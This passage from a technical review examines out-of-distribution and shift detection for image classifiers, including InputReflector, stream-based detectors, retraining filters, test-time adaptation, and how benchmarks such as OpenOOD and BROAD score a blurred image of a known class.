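The p-values can come from one image or from several. Cai and Koutsoukos's first detector uses a variational autoencoder to generate ten slightly different reconstructions of each image and computes a p-value from each reconstruction error. It adds up the logarithms of $M$ over time, subtracting a constant at each step to keep the sum near zero in normal operation. Their second detector uses a network trained to map normal images close to one point. It scores each image by how far from that point the network maps it, and combines the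 p-values of the last ten camera images.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on a simulated emergency braking system, in which a network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. The network had trained with little or no rain. In 92 of 200 test drives, the rain grew heavier than in training. In one example, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the car crashed. Both methods detected the heavier rain within a second on average, with very few false alarms. However, Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for settings with fewer than two false alarms and a short delay, apparently on the same 200 drives, so the detectors could do worse on new drives. Successive camera images are also similar, so their p-values aren't independent, and the theory behind $M$ doesn't guarantee a particular false alarm rate.

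Ten reconstructions of one image make its score less random but add no information about the scene. *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* (Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues) compared $M$ with the average score of several reconstructions in an image classification test, and neither was consistently better. The paper's detector, trained on MNIST, separated MNIST digits from digits on coloured backgrounds with an AUROC above 99.5%. In three tests with unknown classes, the AUROC was about 94%, 84% and 69%. People can still read the coloured digits, so a detector that should accept them would need almost the opposite behaviour, separating unknown classes well and coloured digits poorly.

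### Camera faults and unknown objects in a stream

A series of images could help separate the two causes, which usually follow different patterns over time. A dirty lens or a wrong exposure setting alters every image until someone corrects it, while an unknown object appears in some images and then disappears. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's test drives, for example, a speed limit sign that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct well briefly raised the first detector's output, which fell again once the car had passed the sign. In the rainy drive, the output kept growing.

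The KS statistic puts a rough lower limit on the share of unusual images in a batch. If a share $\beta$ of the images is unusual, the batch's distribution of confidences can't differ from the one in normal operation by more than $\beta$, apart from chance variation. This holds even if the unusual images have completely different confidences, because the rest are normal. For example, if a batch of 100 has a statistic of 0.50, chance can explain about 0.16 of it at the 1% level, which leaves at least 0.34. At least about a third of the images must then come from something other than normal operation, so a few stray objects can't be the cause.

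A small statistic is less informative because it could come from a few unknown objects or from a mild blur on every image. If 10 of 1,000 images show clothing, the clothing can shift the distribution by at most 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.05, and the test will usually miss it. A monitor therefore also needs to check each image. If the stream shows that every image has become blurred, this check could compare each new image with other recent ones instead of with clean calibration images, and a shirt may stand out again among blurred digits.

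Neither Sun and Lampert nor Cai and Koutsoukos tested this use of a stream. Sun and Lampert studied camera faults and new classes in separate experiments, and Cai and Koutsoukos varied only the rain in their braking test. A fair test would need streams with a camera fault, streams with occasional unknown objects, and streams with both, and would measure how often the monitor identifies the cause correctly.

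The inference fails when the whole scene is new. If someone moves a camera to a shop that sells only unfamiliar products, every image shows an unknown class even though the lens is clean. Sun and Lampert's batches of new animals are an example, and in the KS statistic they look like a camera fault. The inference also fails when only the mix of familiar classes changes, as in their example of a supermarket where customers start buying only cheap products. Each image is then normal, but the distribution of confidences may shift.

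Video adds a further problem because one object can stay in view for a whole batch. At 20 images a second, a shoe that lies in front of the camera for five seconds fills a batch of 100. KS(conf) assumes independent images, and Sun and Lampert leave its adaptation to video for future work. Taking images farther apart would help but delay the alarm. A dirty lens can also affect only one corner of the picture. It then alters only the objects that pass through that corner, so the effect looks more like an occasional unknown object.

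Measuring the images themselves could resolve some of these cases. Dario and colleagues' monitor for landing aircraft already records brightness and the number of edges. If the confidences shift and every image has fewer edges than before, a blurred lens is the more likely cause, although images also lose edges when the camera turns towards a blank wall. If edges and brightness stay in their usual range, a new scene or a new mix of classes is more likely.

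## What the system does with an image marked as transformed

InputReflector passes an image that it has marked as transformed to a second network, which finds the most similar training image. The system then outputs that training image's label instead of the classifier's answer, leaving the input's pixels unchanged. Xiao and colleagues call this reflection. For example, if the classifier reads a brightened "7" as a "1", reflection corrects the error when the most similar training image is a "7".

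### The quadruplet network and the lookup

The detector's embedding would be a poor basis for this search, because its loss compares only images of the same class and so doesn't keep sevens away from ones. Xiao and colleagues train a separate quadruplet network for it, adapting a design that Chen and colleagues published in 2017 for recognising the same person in different camera images. It starts with the classifier's feature layers, like the detector, but its loss groups images by label:

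$$L = \text{mean}\big[\max(d_{ap} - d_{an} + m_1,\ 0)\big] + \text{mean}\big[\max(d_{ap} - d_{nn} + m_2,\ 0)\big]$$

The means run over all images in a training batch, each serving once as the anchor. For each anchor, the three distances are:

- $d_{ap}$, from the anchor to the farthest image with the same label
- $d_{an}$, from the anchor to the nearest image with a different label
- $d_{nn}$, between the two closest images whose labels differ from each other and from the anchor's

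The first margin, $m_1$, is larger than the second. Suppose the anchor is a "7", the farthest other "7" in the batch is 0.9 away, the nearest "1" is 0.7 away, and a "4" and a "9" are 0.6 apart. With margins of 1.0 and 0.5, the first term, which is the ordinary triplet loss, is 0.9 − 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.2. The second term is 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8. It pushes the "4" and the "9" apart, although neither is a "7", so that the spread within any class becomes smaller than the gap between any two other classes.

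The 2021 preprint describes how training picks these farthest and nearest images, which it calls the hardest examples. The 2022 paper omits the procedure. The hardest examples are the most likely to violate a margin and so give a nonzero loss. Random triplets would be simpler to pick, but the network would learn nothing from most of them, because a "7" and a "0", for example, are usually far enough apart already to give a loss of zero. A drawback of using the hardest examples is that a mislabelled or unreadable training image is often the farthest from its class, so training will select it repeatedly.

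After training, the system stores the embedding of every training image. For a new image, it computes the embedding, finds the nearest stored one and returns its label. This method is more sensitive to a single odd training image than a vote among several neighbours would be. It also has no distance limit, so it returns a label however far away the nearest image is.

### Accuracy after reflection

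Xiao and colleagues first tested reflection on transformed images alone, using networks trained without any of the six transformations. Reflection improved the classifiers' accuracy by 47.34%, presumably in percentage points, since without it a classifier gets almost none of these images right.

They then tested the whole tool on normal and transformed images together. Average accuracy rose by 30.78 points, from 49.3% to 80.09%. The starting figure is low because of how they chose the images. The nine classifiers average 92.0% on normal images, so if half the test images are transformed and the classifiers get all of those wrong, average accuracy would be about 46%. The actual figure is slightly higher, perhaps because some images never cause an error within the tested range.

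If the tool keeps the classifiers' accuracy on normal images, an overall accuracy of 80.09% means it classifies about two thirds of the transformed images correctly. Much of the remaining error comes from the detector, which recognised only 75.53% of transformed images, so the others never reached the lookup.

### Retraining on blurred images

A simpler remedy is data augmentation, which here means doubling the training set with blurred copies of its images and retraining the classifier. The table shows percent accuracy on normal and transformed images combined, averaged over the nine dataset-classifier pairs. The last two columns come from a second experiment that added zoomed images to the training set.

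| Transformation | Original classifier | Retrained, blur | InputReflector, blur | Retrained, blur and zoom | InputReflector, blur and zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 50.8 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| Brightness | 49.5 | 79.3 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 79.3 |
| Contrast | 49.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| Zoom | 50.4 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Rotation | 48.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
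| Shear | 47.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
| All six | 49.3 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.6 |

Retraining with blur alone reaches 79.71%. InputReflector's lead is 0.38 points, which Xiao and colleagues don't consider significant, so retraining achieves nearly all of the 30.78-point gain without a detector or a lookup. InputReflector is about 2 points better on brightness and contrast and slightly worse on the other four transformations.

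Adding zoomed images to the training data improves both InputReflector and the retrained classifier by 6 to 7 points on zoom, but helps neither with unfamiliar transformations. On the four transformations that are still new, the retrained classifier falls from 76.0% to 74.7%. This supports the recommendation by Xiao and colleagues that a production version should train on a representative set of transformations, because training on a transformation at least improves results on that transformation.

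InputReflector leaves the original classifier unchanged, which can matter if retraining would require a new safety approval. But it needs access to the classifier's feature layers, so someone who can only send images to the classifier and read its answers can't use it.

### The OOD alarm and the accuracy figure

InputReflector's clearest advantage over retraining is that it can raise an alarm when given an image of a shirt, whereas a retrained digit classifier still labels the shirt as a digit. However, Xiao and colleagues measured alarms and accuracy in separate tests, and good results in both may need different thresholds.

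For example, with ConvNet on MNIST, the tool's accuracy on normal and blurred digits was 99.36%. If a needless alarm counts as an error, the tool raised one for at most about 1.3% of the blurred digits. But in the alarm test for the same digits, the detector ranked OOD images above blurred ones no better than chance. An upper threshold that avoids alarms on almost all blurred digits would therefore catch at most about half of the OOD images.

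Xiao and colleagues don't say how they counted alarms. They may instead have left images with an alarm out of the accuracy figure, in which case 99.36% may describe only the digits that the detector let through. A fair comparison with retraining would fix both thresholds once and report accuracy, needless alarms and missed OOD images together.

### Adversarial training images

Some additions to the training set make a classifier worse. Xiao and colleagues added adversarial images, made with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes every pixel by a small amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. These images fooled the classifiers 78.6% of the time. Both the retrained classifiers and InputReflector trained on blurred and adversarial images together:

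| Method | Normal images | Normal and transformed images |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 92.0% | 48.9% |
| Retrained | 89.9% | 74.1% |
| InputReflector | 92.5% | 75.4% |

Retraining lowers performance on normal images by about 2 points. InputReflector avoids this loss because normal images still go to the original classifier. On the mixed set, both methods do 4 to 6 points worse than on blurred images alone, and InputReflector's lead is still only 1.4 points.

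The unchanged classifier is enough to explain the result on normal images. Xiao and colleagues instead credit the selection of training examples, which they say filters out many adversarial images. The selection seems more likely to favor such images, because it looks for the hardest examples. An adversarial "7" that the feature layers mistake for a "1" lies far from other sevens and close to ones, so the rule would tend to pick it.

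### Time costs

The reported deployment times are 2.86 seconds for InputReflector, 0.98 seconds for the retrained classifier and 34.33 seconds for SelfChecker. Training took 39.5 minutes for InputReflector, 42 minutes for the retrained classifier and more than an hour for SelfChecker.

Xiao and colleagues give the deployment times per test image, which is very unlikely to be right. At that speed, testing SelfChecker once on 10,000 normal images for each of the nine pairs and 10,000 transformed images for each of the 54 combinations would have taken about 250 days. Sun and Lampert needed only 12 milliseconds per image for ResNet50, a much larger network than ConvNet. The times probably refer to a larger batch, perhaps a whole test set. The ratios are more useful, and they show that InputReflector takes about three times as long as a classifier alone and a twelfth as long as SelfChecker.

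The extra time goes into computing the embeddings and searching for the nearest training image. The search time depends on the number of training images but not on image size, because the embeddings have a fixed length. A simple search through 1.2 million images would need 20 times as many comparisons as one through MNIST's 60,000.

### What a wrong label from the detector costs

The detector can make six kinds of mistake:

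| Image | Detector's label | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Transformed | The lookup's answer, usually right, after a longer wait |
| Normal | OOD | A needless alarm |
| Transformed | Normal | The classifier's answer, often wrong |
| Transformed | OOD | A needless alarm |
| OOD | Normal | A wrong answer with no alarm |
| OOD | Transformed | A wrong answer with no alarm |

The last two mistakes are the most dangerous, because nobody learns that the image showed no known class. Marking a shirt as transformed is no better than marking it as normal, since the lookup can only return a digit. A limit on the distance in the lookup would let the system still raise an alarm.

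Marking a normal image as transformed does very little harm, and one result suggests that it happens often. In the test with adversarial training images, InputReflector did slightly better on normal images than the original classifier. The gain can't have come from the classifier's own answers, so the lookup must have handled some normal images and corrected more answers than it made wrong.

The second result comes from the error-causing DLFuzz images, which the detector could barely tell from normal ones. The classifiers got all of them wrong, while InputReflector got 58% right, so the detector must have marked at least 58% as transformed, unless Xiao and colleagues skipped it for this test. If they used it, it probably marks a large share of normal images as transformed too.

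If so, the lower threshold may do little beyond saving time, and the system could send every image to the lookup. Testing this version would show how much of the accuracy depends on telling normal and transformed images apart, but the published results don't include it.

### Filtering images before retraining

A system can also use the check to decide which images to retrain on. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) studies two factory inspection systems that classify products as good or defective, one for the print on popsicle sticks and one for glass bottles. Their developers want to retrain them regularly on recent images. Nobody has time to label these images, so the classifier's own predictions serve as labels. If it misclassifies a blurred image, retraining on that image reinforces the mistake.

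Their method removes risky images in two stages:

1. Discard images on which the classifier has low confidence. The confidence first goes through a temperature adjustment, chosen on validation images so that confidence matches actual accuracy. The threshold is the lowest one that gives an F1 score of 95% on the validation images.
2. Discard images that differ too much from the original training images. An autoencoder compresses each image to 64 numbers, and a histogram adds the distribution of its colour values. An Isolation Forest, a method that finds points which are easy to separate from the rest, learns from the original images and decides whether a new one fits.

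The second stage needs to tolerate moderate changes and reject harmful ones. Abbassi and colleagues tuned it with altered copies whose strengths experts had checked. For the sticks, a blur with a standard deviation of 2 or 3 pixels counts as moderate and one of 5 or 10 as harmful. Brightness factors of 1.5 and 1.8 are moderate, and 2.5 and 3 are harmful. The moderate and harmful groups correspond to InputReflector's transformed and extremely transformed groups, but here people set the strengths, while InputReflector bases them on the classifier's failures.

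They tested the filter on 356 stick images and 455 bottle images from periods when the classifiers did badly in the factory:

| | Sticks | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among all images | 23.8% | 32.8% |
| Images that passed both stages | 59.2% | 36.9% |
| Wrong labels among images that passed | 15.0% | 14.9% |
| Correctly labelled images rejected, as a share of all images | 26.0% | 35.9% |

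The abstract reports that less than 9% of wrongly labelled data remains after filtering, but that figure is a share of all production images. Among the images that the classifier learns from, about one label in seven is wrong. Confidence alone was almost useless for filtering the bottle images, since 96% of them passed the first stage and nearly a third of those had wrong labels.

Abbassi and colleagues then retrained the classifiers. The table shows F1 scores in percent on the original validation images and on the factory images:

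| Classifier | Sticks, original | Sticks, factory | Bottles, original | Bottles, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.2 | 45.8 | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Retrained on all factory images | 91.7 | 48.8 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| Retrained on filtered images | 88.0 | 59.7 | 93.8 | 79.1 |

Filtering clearly helped with the bottles, where retraining on everything did serious damage. The abstract's claim that the method doesn't worsen results on the original data holds for the bottles but not for the sticks, whose score fell by 5.2 points. A score of 59.7% is also far below the 90% the engineers required before deployment. The factory scores include images the classifiers had just learned from, so performance on new images could be lower.

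The causes differed too. A damaged ink dispenser had smudged the prints on the sticks, a kind of defect absent from the training images. The bottle images were overexposed, and some showed a new defect, an open mark in the glass. According to the experts, the filter discarded most of the bottles with the new defect and kept images that were only brighter. InputReflector aims for the same separation between new content and changed appearance.

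A mistake is more serious here than in InputReflector, where a lookup that gives a shirt the label "1" makes only one answer wrong. Here, a wrongly labelled image that passes the filter changes the classifier and can affect every later answer.

### Undoing the transformation

Since 2025, several methods have tried to change the image itself. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, search for the rotation, scaling and shear that make an image look most like the training data, and give the result to the unchanged classifier. They measure this likeness with an existing OOD score $S$, where a low value means a familiar image. The method has two checks:

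- It starts the search only if $S(x)$ is above a threshold $\tau$.
- It uses the new version only if its score is lower than the original's.

The first check prevents needless correction, which harms normal images. Lindner and colleagues choose $\tau$ on validation images with the same transformations. They compared roughly twenty scores and nine search methods, and the best combination was a distance-based score with random search, followed by small adjustments to the best candidate.

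On photographs of rotated objects on varied backgrounds, this raised ResNet50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. Using a score based on logits instead raised it only to 48.3%. Averaging the classifier's predictions over altered copies of each image gave an accuracy of 54.9%.

The method needs no training, but the developer must name the possible transformations in advance. The search can only reverse changes that keep the information in the image. It can turn a "7" upright but can't restore detail removed by a strong blur or clipped brightness. Lindner and colleagues point out that a typical-looking result need not have the right orientation. An upside-down "6" looks like a typical "9", so the first check would leave it unchanged.

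As defined, the two checks always pass an image to the classifier, so a shirt would reach it in whatever position looks most like a digit. The system could reject such inputs by comparing the score after the search with $\tau$. This would work if a rotated "7" falls below $\tau$ once it is upright while a shirt stays above it in every position. The result would be similar to InputReflector's three-way decision but with only one threshold. A trouser leg turned upright might still pass as a "1".

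*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) generates many versions of an image and uses large pretrained models to rank them by how typical they look.

Diffusion models can replace some lost detail with plausible invented detail. *SteeringTTA* (2025) compares diffusion-based restoration methods on ImageNet photographs with 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Without restoration, average accuracy was 18.41%. DiffPure, which adds a little noise and then removes it, lowered accuracy to 12.85%, while DDA, a method designed for corrupted images, raised it to 31.07%. A general cleaning step can therefore be worse than none, and even DDA left about two thirds of the images misclassified.

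### Adapting the classifier in use

Test-time adaptation keeps updating the classifier on the unlabelled images it receives. A common method, Tent, adjusts the classifier's scaling parameters to concentrate its class probabilities, which often corrects errors on blurred or noisy images. But Tent also concentrates the probabilities for images of unknown classes. If the classifier gives a house number a 40% probability of being a truck, an update may raise this to 60%, which makes the image harder to detect as out-of-distribution.

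In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured this effect on batches split evenly between corrupted CIFAR-10 images and corrupted house numbers. The unadapted classifier got 81.74% of the CIFAR-10 images right and separated the two groups with an AUROC of 77.89%. Tent raised the accuracy to 85.26% but lowered the AUROC to 70.02%. The table also includes two methods designed for streams with unknown classes. Its last two columns show results with a confidence threshold chosen to balance both groups.

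| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | Known classes, accepted and correct | House numbers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 59.8% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 73.0% | 44.0% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 65.2% | 89.5% |

SoTTA learns only from images on which the classifier is confident, but this evidently doesn't exclude the house numbers. UniEnt first estimates which images show unknown classes, then makes the classifier less confident on those and more confident on the rest. It detects house numbers much better, but when it rejects nine in ten of them, its accuracy on known classes falls by about 19 points.

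Two other papers from 2026 focus on this trade-off. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* examines the limits of lowering confidence on suspected unknown images and instead adds losses that control the length of the embeddings. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* stresses that a camera fault affects unknown objects as well as known ones, so the classifier must decide which degraded images it can safely learn from. InputReflector's detector makes the same decision before the lookup, but an adapting classifier's mistakes also affect its later predictions.

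## How the definition of a correct decision changes the results

Repairing a blurred image, or learning from it, makes sense only if the system should classify it, and researchers disagree about that. Suppose a classifier trained to recognize dogs receives a blurred photograph of a dog. Some benchmarks count an alarm as a mistake, some count the absence of an alarm as a mistake, and others decide based on whether the classifier labeled the photograph correctly. A detector can therefore score well in one paper and badly in another even if it makes the same decisions in both.

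### Four views of a blurred dog

Yang and colleagues think the system should accept altered images of known classes. They introduced full-spectrum detection because earlier researchers had either left such images out of their tests or counted them as OOD. They think this contradicts machine learning's primary goal of generalising beyond the training data. Zhang and colleagues, who included the task in OpenOOD v1.5, give two further reasons. A person sorting pictures into dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new. Also, a classifier usually withholds its answer when the detector flags an image, so flagging a blurred dog may discard a correct answer.

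Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, in *Expecting The Unexpected*, take the opposite view. Their 2024 benchmark, BROAD, requires a detector to flag altered images of known classes along with several other kinds of shift. They agree that many people prefer a classifier that copes with blur, but coping is hard, and raising a warning may be easier than giving the right answer. Some research suggests that training for robustness lowers accuracy on normal images, although others dispute this. Many detectors work on an already trained classifier and leave its accuracy unchanged. Some shifts also matter even when the classifier is right, for example when a system has to know whether a picture is computer-generated. CovariateFlow and other detectors of covariate shift also aim to flag altered images of known classes.

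For Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, the right decision depends on the classifier's answer. They argue that a monitor's real task is to stop wrong answers, and that detecting unfamiliar images is only a substitute for it. With $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $\Omega(x)$ for the true label, they define the classifier's scope as

$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

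The ideal monitor accepts every image in $D_f$ and rejects every other image. It accepts the blurred image of a dog if the classifier says "dog" and rejects it if the classifier says "cat". It always rejects an image of an object outside the classifier's classes, because no label the classifier can give is correct.

They prefer this rule partly because they find "out-of-distribution" (OOD) too vague. For example, brightening CIFAR-10 photographs lowers a ResNet-34's accuracy by about 13%, but the network still gets more than 80% right, and there is no clear way to decide whether these photographs are OOD. They also cite a finding that in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, even ordinary test images almost always lie outside the region that the training images span. Asking people to label OOD images doesn't solve the problem either, since an image that is hard for people isn't necessarily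 hard for the network.

Their own rule doesn't completely avoid the vagueness. They ask whether one extremely bright photograph in their example still shows a dog, but determining $\Omega(x)$ requires answering the same question. If nobody can recognise what a photograph shows, the test result depends on whether the tester keeps the original label.

InputReflector puts transformed images, such as a blurred image of a dog, in their own category because it has a step for repairing them. One of its two tests separates transformed images from normal ones, so it treats blur as something to detect, as BROAD does. The other separates OOD images from all the rest, which is a form of full-spectrum detection. The classifier gets the transformed images in these tests wrong, so the tests can't show how the tool handles blurred images that need no repair.

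### One detector under three rules

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a detector checks 3,000 images:

| Images | Number | Classifier wrong | Detector rejects | Rejected and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Blurred, known classes | 1,000 | 400 | 700 | 380 |
| OOD | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

If blurred images count as normal, the detector should accept 2,000 images but wrongly rejects 750 of them, or 37.5%. If blurred images count as shifts, it should reject 2,000 images and catches 1,600, or 80%, with false alarms on only 5% of the normal images. If only OOD images and images the classifier gets wrong should cause an alarm, it catches 1,310 of 1,450, about 90%, but also rejects 340 of the 1,550 images the classifier gets right, about 22%.

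Suppose a second detector treats normal and OOD images as the first one does but hardly reacts to blur. It rejects only 100 blurred images, and the classifier gets 90 of them wrong.

| What should cause an alarm | First detector: caught | First detector: false alarms | Second detector: caught | Second detector: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images only | 90% | 37.5% | 90% | 7.5% |
| OOD and all blurred images | 80% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
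| OOD images and all errors | 90% | 22% | 70% | 2% |

The second detector is clearly better under the first rule and clearly worse under the second. Under the third, the first detector misses 140 errors and raises 340 needless alarms, while the second misses 430 and raises 30. The first is therefore better if a missed error is more than about 7% worse than a needless alarm. Under InputReflector's rule, both get all the blurred images wrong because neither can label an image "transformed".

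Under the third rule, the detector's score also depends on the classifier. Suppose the developers retrain the classifier so that it gets only 100 of the 1,000 blurred images wrong, and the detector rejects 95 of those. If the detector still rejects 700 blurred images in total, its false alarm rate rises from 22% to 34%, even though its behavior has not changed.

The false alarm rate also depends on the share of blurred images. Under the first rule, it is 37.5% when half of the images of known classes are blurred, but it would be about 5.6% with 10 blurred images for every 1,000 normal ones.

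### Counting altered images as normal

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran the same detectors with and without altered images among those to accept. For the ImageNet version, the normal images are 45,000 photographs from ImageNet. The full-spectrum version adds images from three collections:

- ImageNet-C, from which they drew 10,000 images spread evenly over 15 corruptions at five severity levels
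- ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in other styles
- ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs for the same classes

The OOD images stay the same, so any change in a detector's AUROC comes from the added images. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for three detectors on an ordinary ResNet-50. GradNorm measures the size of a gradient inside the network, and SHE compares the image's embedding with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

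| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

Most of the tested detectors lost more than 10 points on near-OOD images. The combined figures hide how poorly the detectors do on the added images, which make up about half of the images to accept. The AUROC of 60.8% for maximum class probability is therefore roughly the average of 76.0% for normal photographs and about 47% for the added ones. This means the detector is no better than guessing at telling a known object in an altered image from an unknown object in a clean one. The same calculation gives about 50% for SHE and a little more for GradNorm.

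MOS, which groups similar classes and uses both the groups and the individual classes, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. By the same calculation, it reached about 60% on the added images. Training the classifier on blends of altered copies of each image, as AugMix does, can also help. AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC on near-OOD images from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the benchmark. On far-OOD images it made no difference to SHE and lowered GradNorm's result by about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images teach the network features that belong to the classes, so unknown objects are less likely to trigger it by accident.

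They also tested two large pretrained networks, CLIP and DINOv2. Without further training, CLIP detected far-OOD images much better than a classifier trained on ImageNet in both versions of the test, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed. DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, beat the ImageNet classifier in every OOD comparison after they trained a simple classification layer on top of it. This suggests that the problem comes partly from how the network learns, not only from how the detector computes its scores.

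Only about a tenth of the accepted images come from ImageNet-C, so the benchmark tests changes in style and new photographs more than blur or brightness. Some of the ImageNet-C images are corrupted at the highest severity, and the argument that a person would still recognise the dog may not hold for them.

The classifier labelled 76.2% of the normal photographs correctly, but only 54.4% of all the images that a full-spectrum detector should accept. A detector with a perfect score on this benchmark would accept all of these images, even though the classifier gets nearly half of them wrong. This could be dangerous in a system that acts on the classifier's answers.

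### Counting altered images as shifts

BROAD also uses ImageNet photographs as its normal images. Its 12 test sets cover five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial images, computer-generated images, corruptions, and photographs that show two known classes at once. Guille-Escuret and colleagues include the last kind because neither label is fully right. If a security system labels a photograph of a knife next to a hat as "hat", it may treat the picture as safe.

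The table shows AUROCs in percent with ResNet-50. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data. The Mahalanobis score is averaged over all layers. The last column shows results for a combination of eight detectors by Guille-Escuret and colleagues.

| Kind of shift | Maximum class probability | ViM | Mahalanobis | Combination |
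|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 67.3 | 81.6 | 72.7 | 80.4 |
| Adversarial images | 61.2 | 62.9 | 71.5 | 75.2 |
| Computer-generated images | 55.6 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Corruptions | 86.7 | 87.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| Two known classes | 67.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 | 60.8 |
| Average | 67.7 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 73.9 |

No detector does well on every kind of input. The Mahalanobis score finds more corrupted images than the other two but rates pictures of two known classes as more familiar than normal photographs.

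All four methods detect corruptions most easily, partly because BROAD uses only the highest severity of its four corruptions (defocus blur, noise, snow and brightness). One difficult dataset, on which maximum class probability reached only 28.6%, also lowers that method's average for new classes. But even on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals that is the easiest of the three sets, it reached 88.3%, compared with 94.1% on blurred images. It therefore tends to flag a strongly blurred photo of a known class, such as a dog, more readily than an unfamiliar plant. BROAD counts flagging the blurred photo as correct, whereas full-spectrum detection counts it as an error.

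The combined detector fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the eight detectors' scores on normal images that the classifier gets right. It treats an image as suspicious if its combination of scores is unusual, even when each score is ordinary by itself. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report a gain of 4.04 points over the best single detector with ResNet-50, but SHE, in the same table, averages 71.9%, so the gain is only about 2 points. The gain is clearer with a vision transformer, at 84.4% against 77.6% for the best single detector. The eight-detector version takes about 11 times as long as running ResNet-50 alone. A version with five fast detectors adds only 19% to the running time and averages 72.3%.

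### The same corruptions, scored as errors

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also scored their detectors on finding mistakes. In this test, the positives are altered images that the classifier gets wrong, and the negatives are normal images that it gets right. The table compares both tests for two corruptions, again with ResNet-50 and AUROCs in percent:

| Detector | Blur, all images | Blur, errors only | Brightness, all images | Brightness, errors only |
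|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 94.1 | 98.3 | 70.3 | 92.8 |
| Energy score | 96.6 | 98.8 | 75.8 | 90.9 |
| GradNorm | 98.0 | 98.9 | 72.5 | 81.2 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 92.9 | 93.1 | 74.0 | 75.2 |

The definition makes little difference for blur. ResNet-50 gets only 15.0% of these strongly blurred images right, so most of them are also errors. The definition matters much more for brightening, where the network gets 55.6% of the images right. Maximum class probability is the worst of the four detectors at finding brightened images but the best at finding brightened images that cause errors. It stays high on many brightened images that the network still classifies correctly, which lowers its score only when the detector is supposed to flag all brightened images. The Mahalanobis score depends less on whether the answer is right.

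Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that the methods' relative performance is remarkably consistent between the two tests, so developers may not have to choose between the two aims. That conclusion is reasonable for severe damage such as their blur, but it doesn't fit the brightness results. Even when results are averaged over all four corruptions, two detectors switch order between the tests. Maximum class probability goes from 86.7% to 95.9%, while Mahalanobis goes from 89.4% to 89.9%. At lower severities, where the classifier gets more images right, the two tests would probably disagree more often.

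The test for errors also leaves out the disputed images, those that are altered but still classified correctly. A brightened image of a dog that the classifier labels "dog" is neither a positive nor a negative, so a detector can reject all such images without lowering its score. Under the rule that Guérin and colleagues propose, each of these rejections is a false alarm.

### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss

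Guérin and colleagues asked how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as normal data and combined each with nine sets of unusual images: three of new classes, three of altered images (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three of adversarial images. With two networks, this gave 54 tests. They knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a detector that rejects exactly those and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

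For new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The missed errors are mistakes on normal images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition. If a classifier gets 8% of 10,000 normal images wrong and the test also contains 10,000 images of new classes, the detector stops all 10,000 wrong answers on the new classes but none of the 800 on normal images. It therefore catches 92.6% of the errors. This share falls as OOD images become rarer, to 11% (100 of 900 errors) if the test contains only 100 of them. Unknown objects are presumably much rarer in most deployed systems than in these tests, so the result probably understates the problem.

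For altered and adversarial images, the detector caught an even smaller share of the errors, and it also rejected many correct answers. If the classifier in the example got 60% of 10,000 blurred images right, a perfect shift detector would still reject all of them, and only 4,000 of those rejections would prevent a mistake.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in the 54 tests, using statistical tests on each pair. Most of these monitors need a threshold, and they chose the one with the best F1 score, which a developer without labelled test data couldn't do. The monitors ranked differently when scored on catching errors than when scored on detecting unusual images. Outside-the-Box, which stores the range of embeddings for each class, caught the most errors but not the most unusual images. The benefits of ReAct, which caps extreme values in the embedding before computing the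 logits, were clearer when it was scored on errors. A developer who picks a monitor from an OOD benchmark may therefore not get the one that best prevents mistakes.

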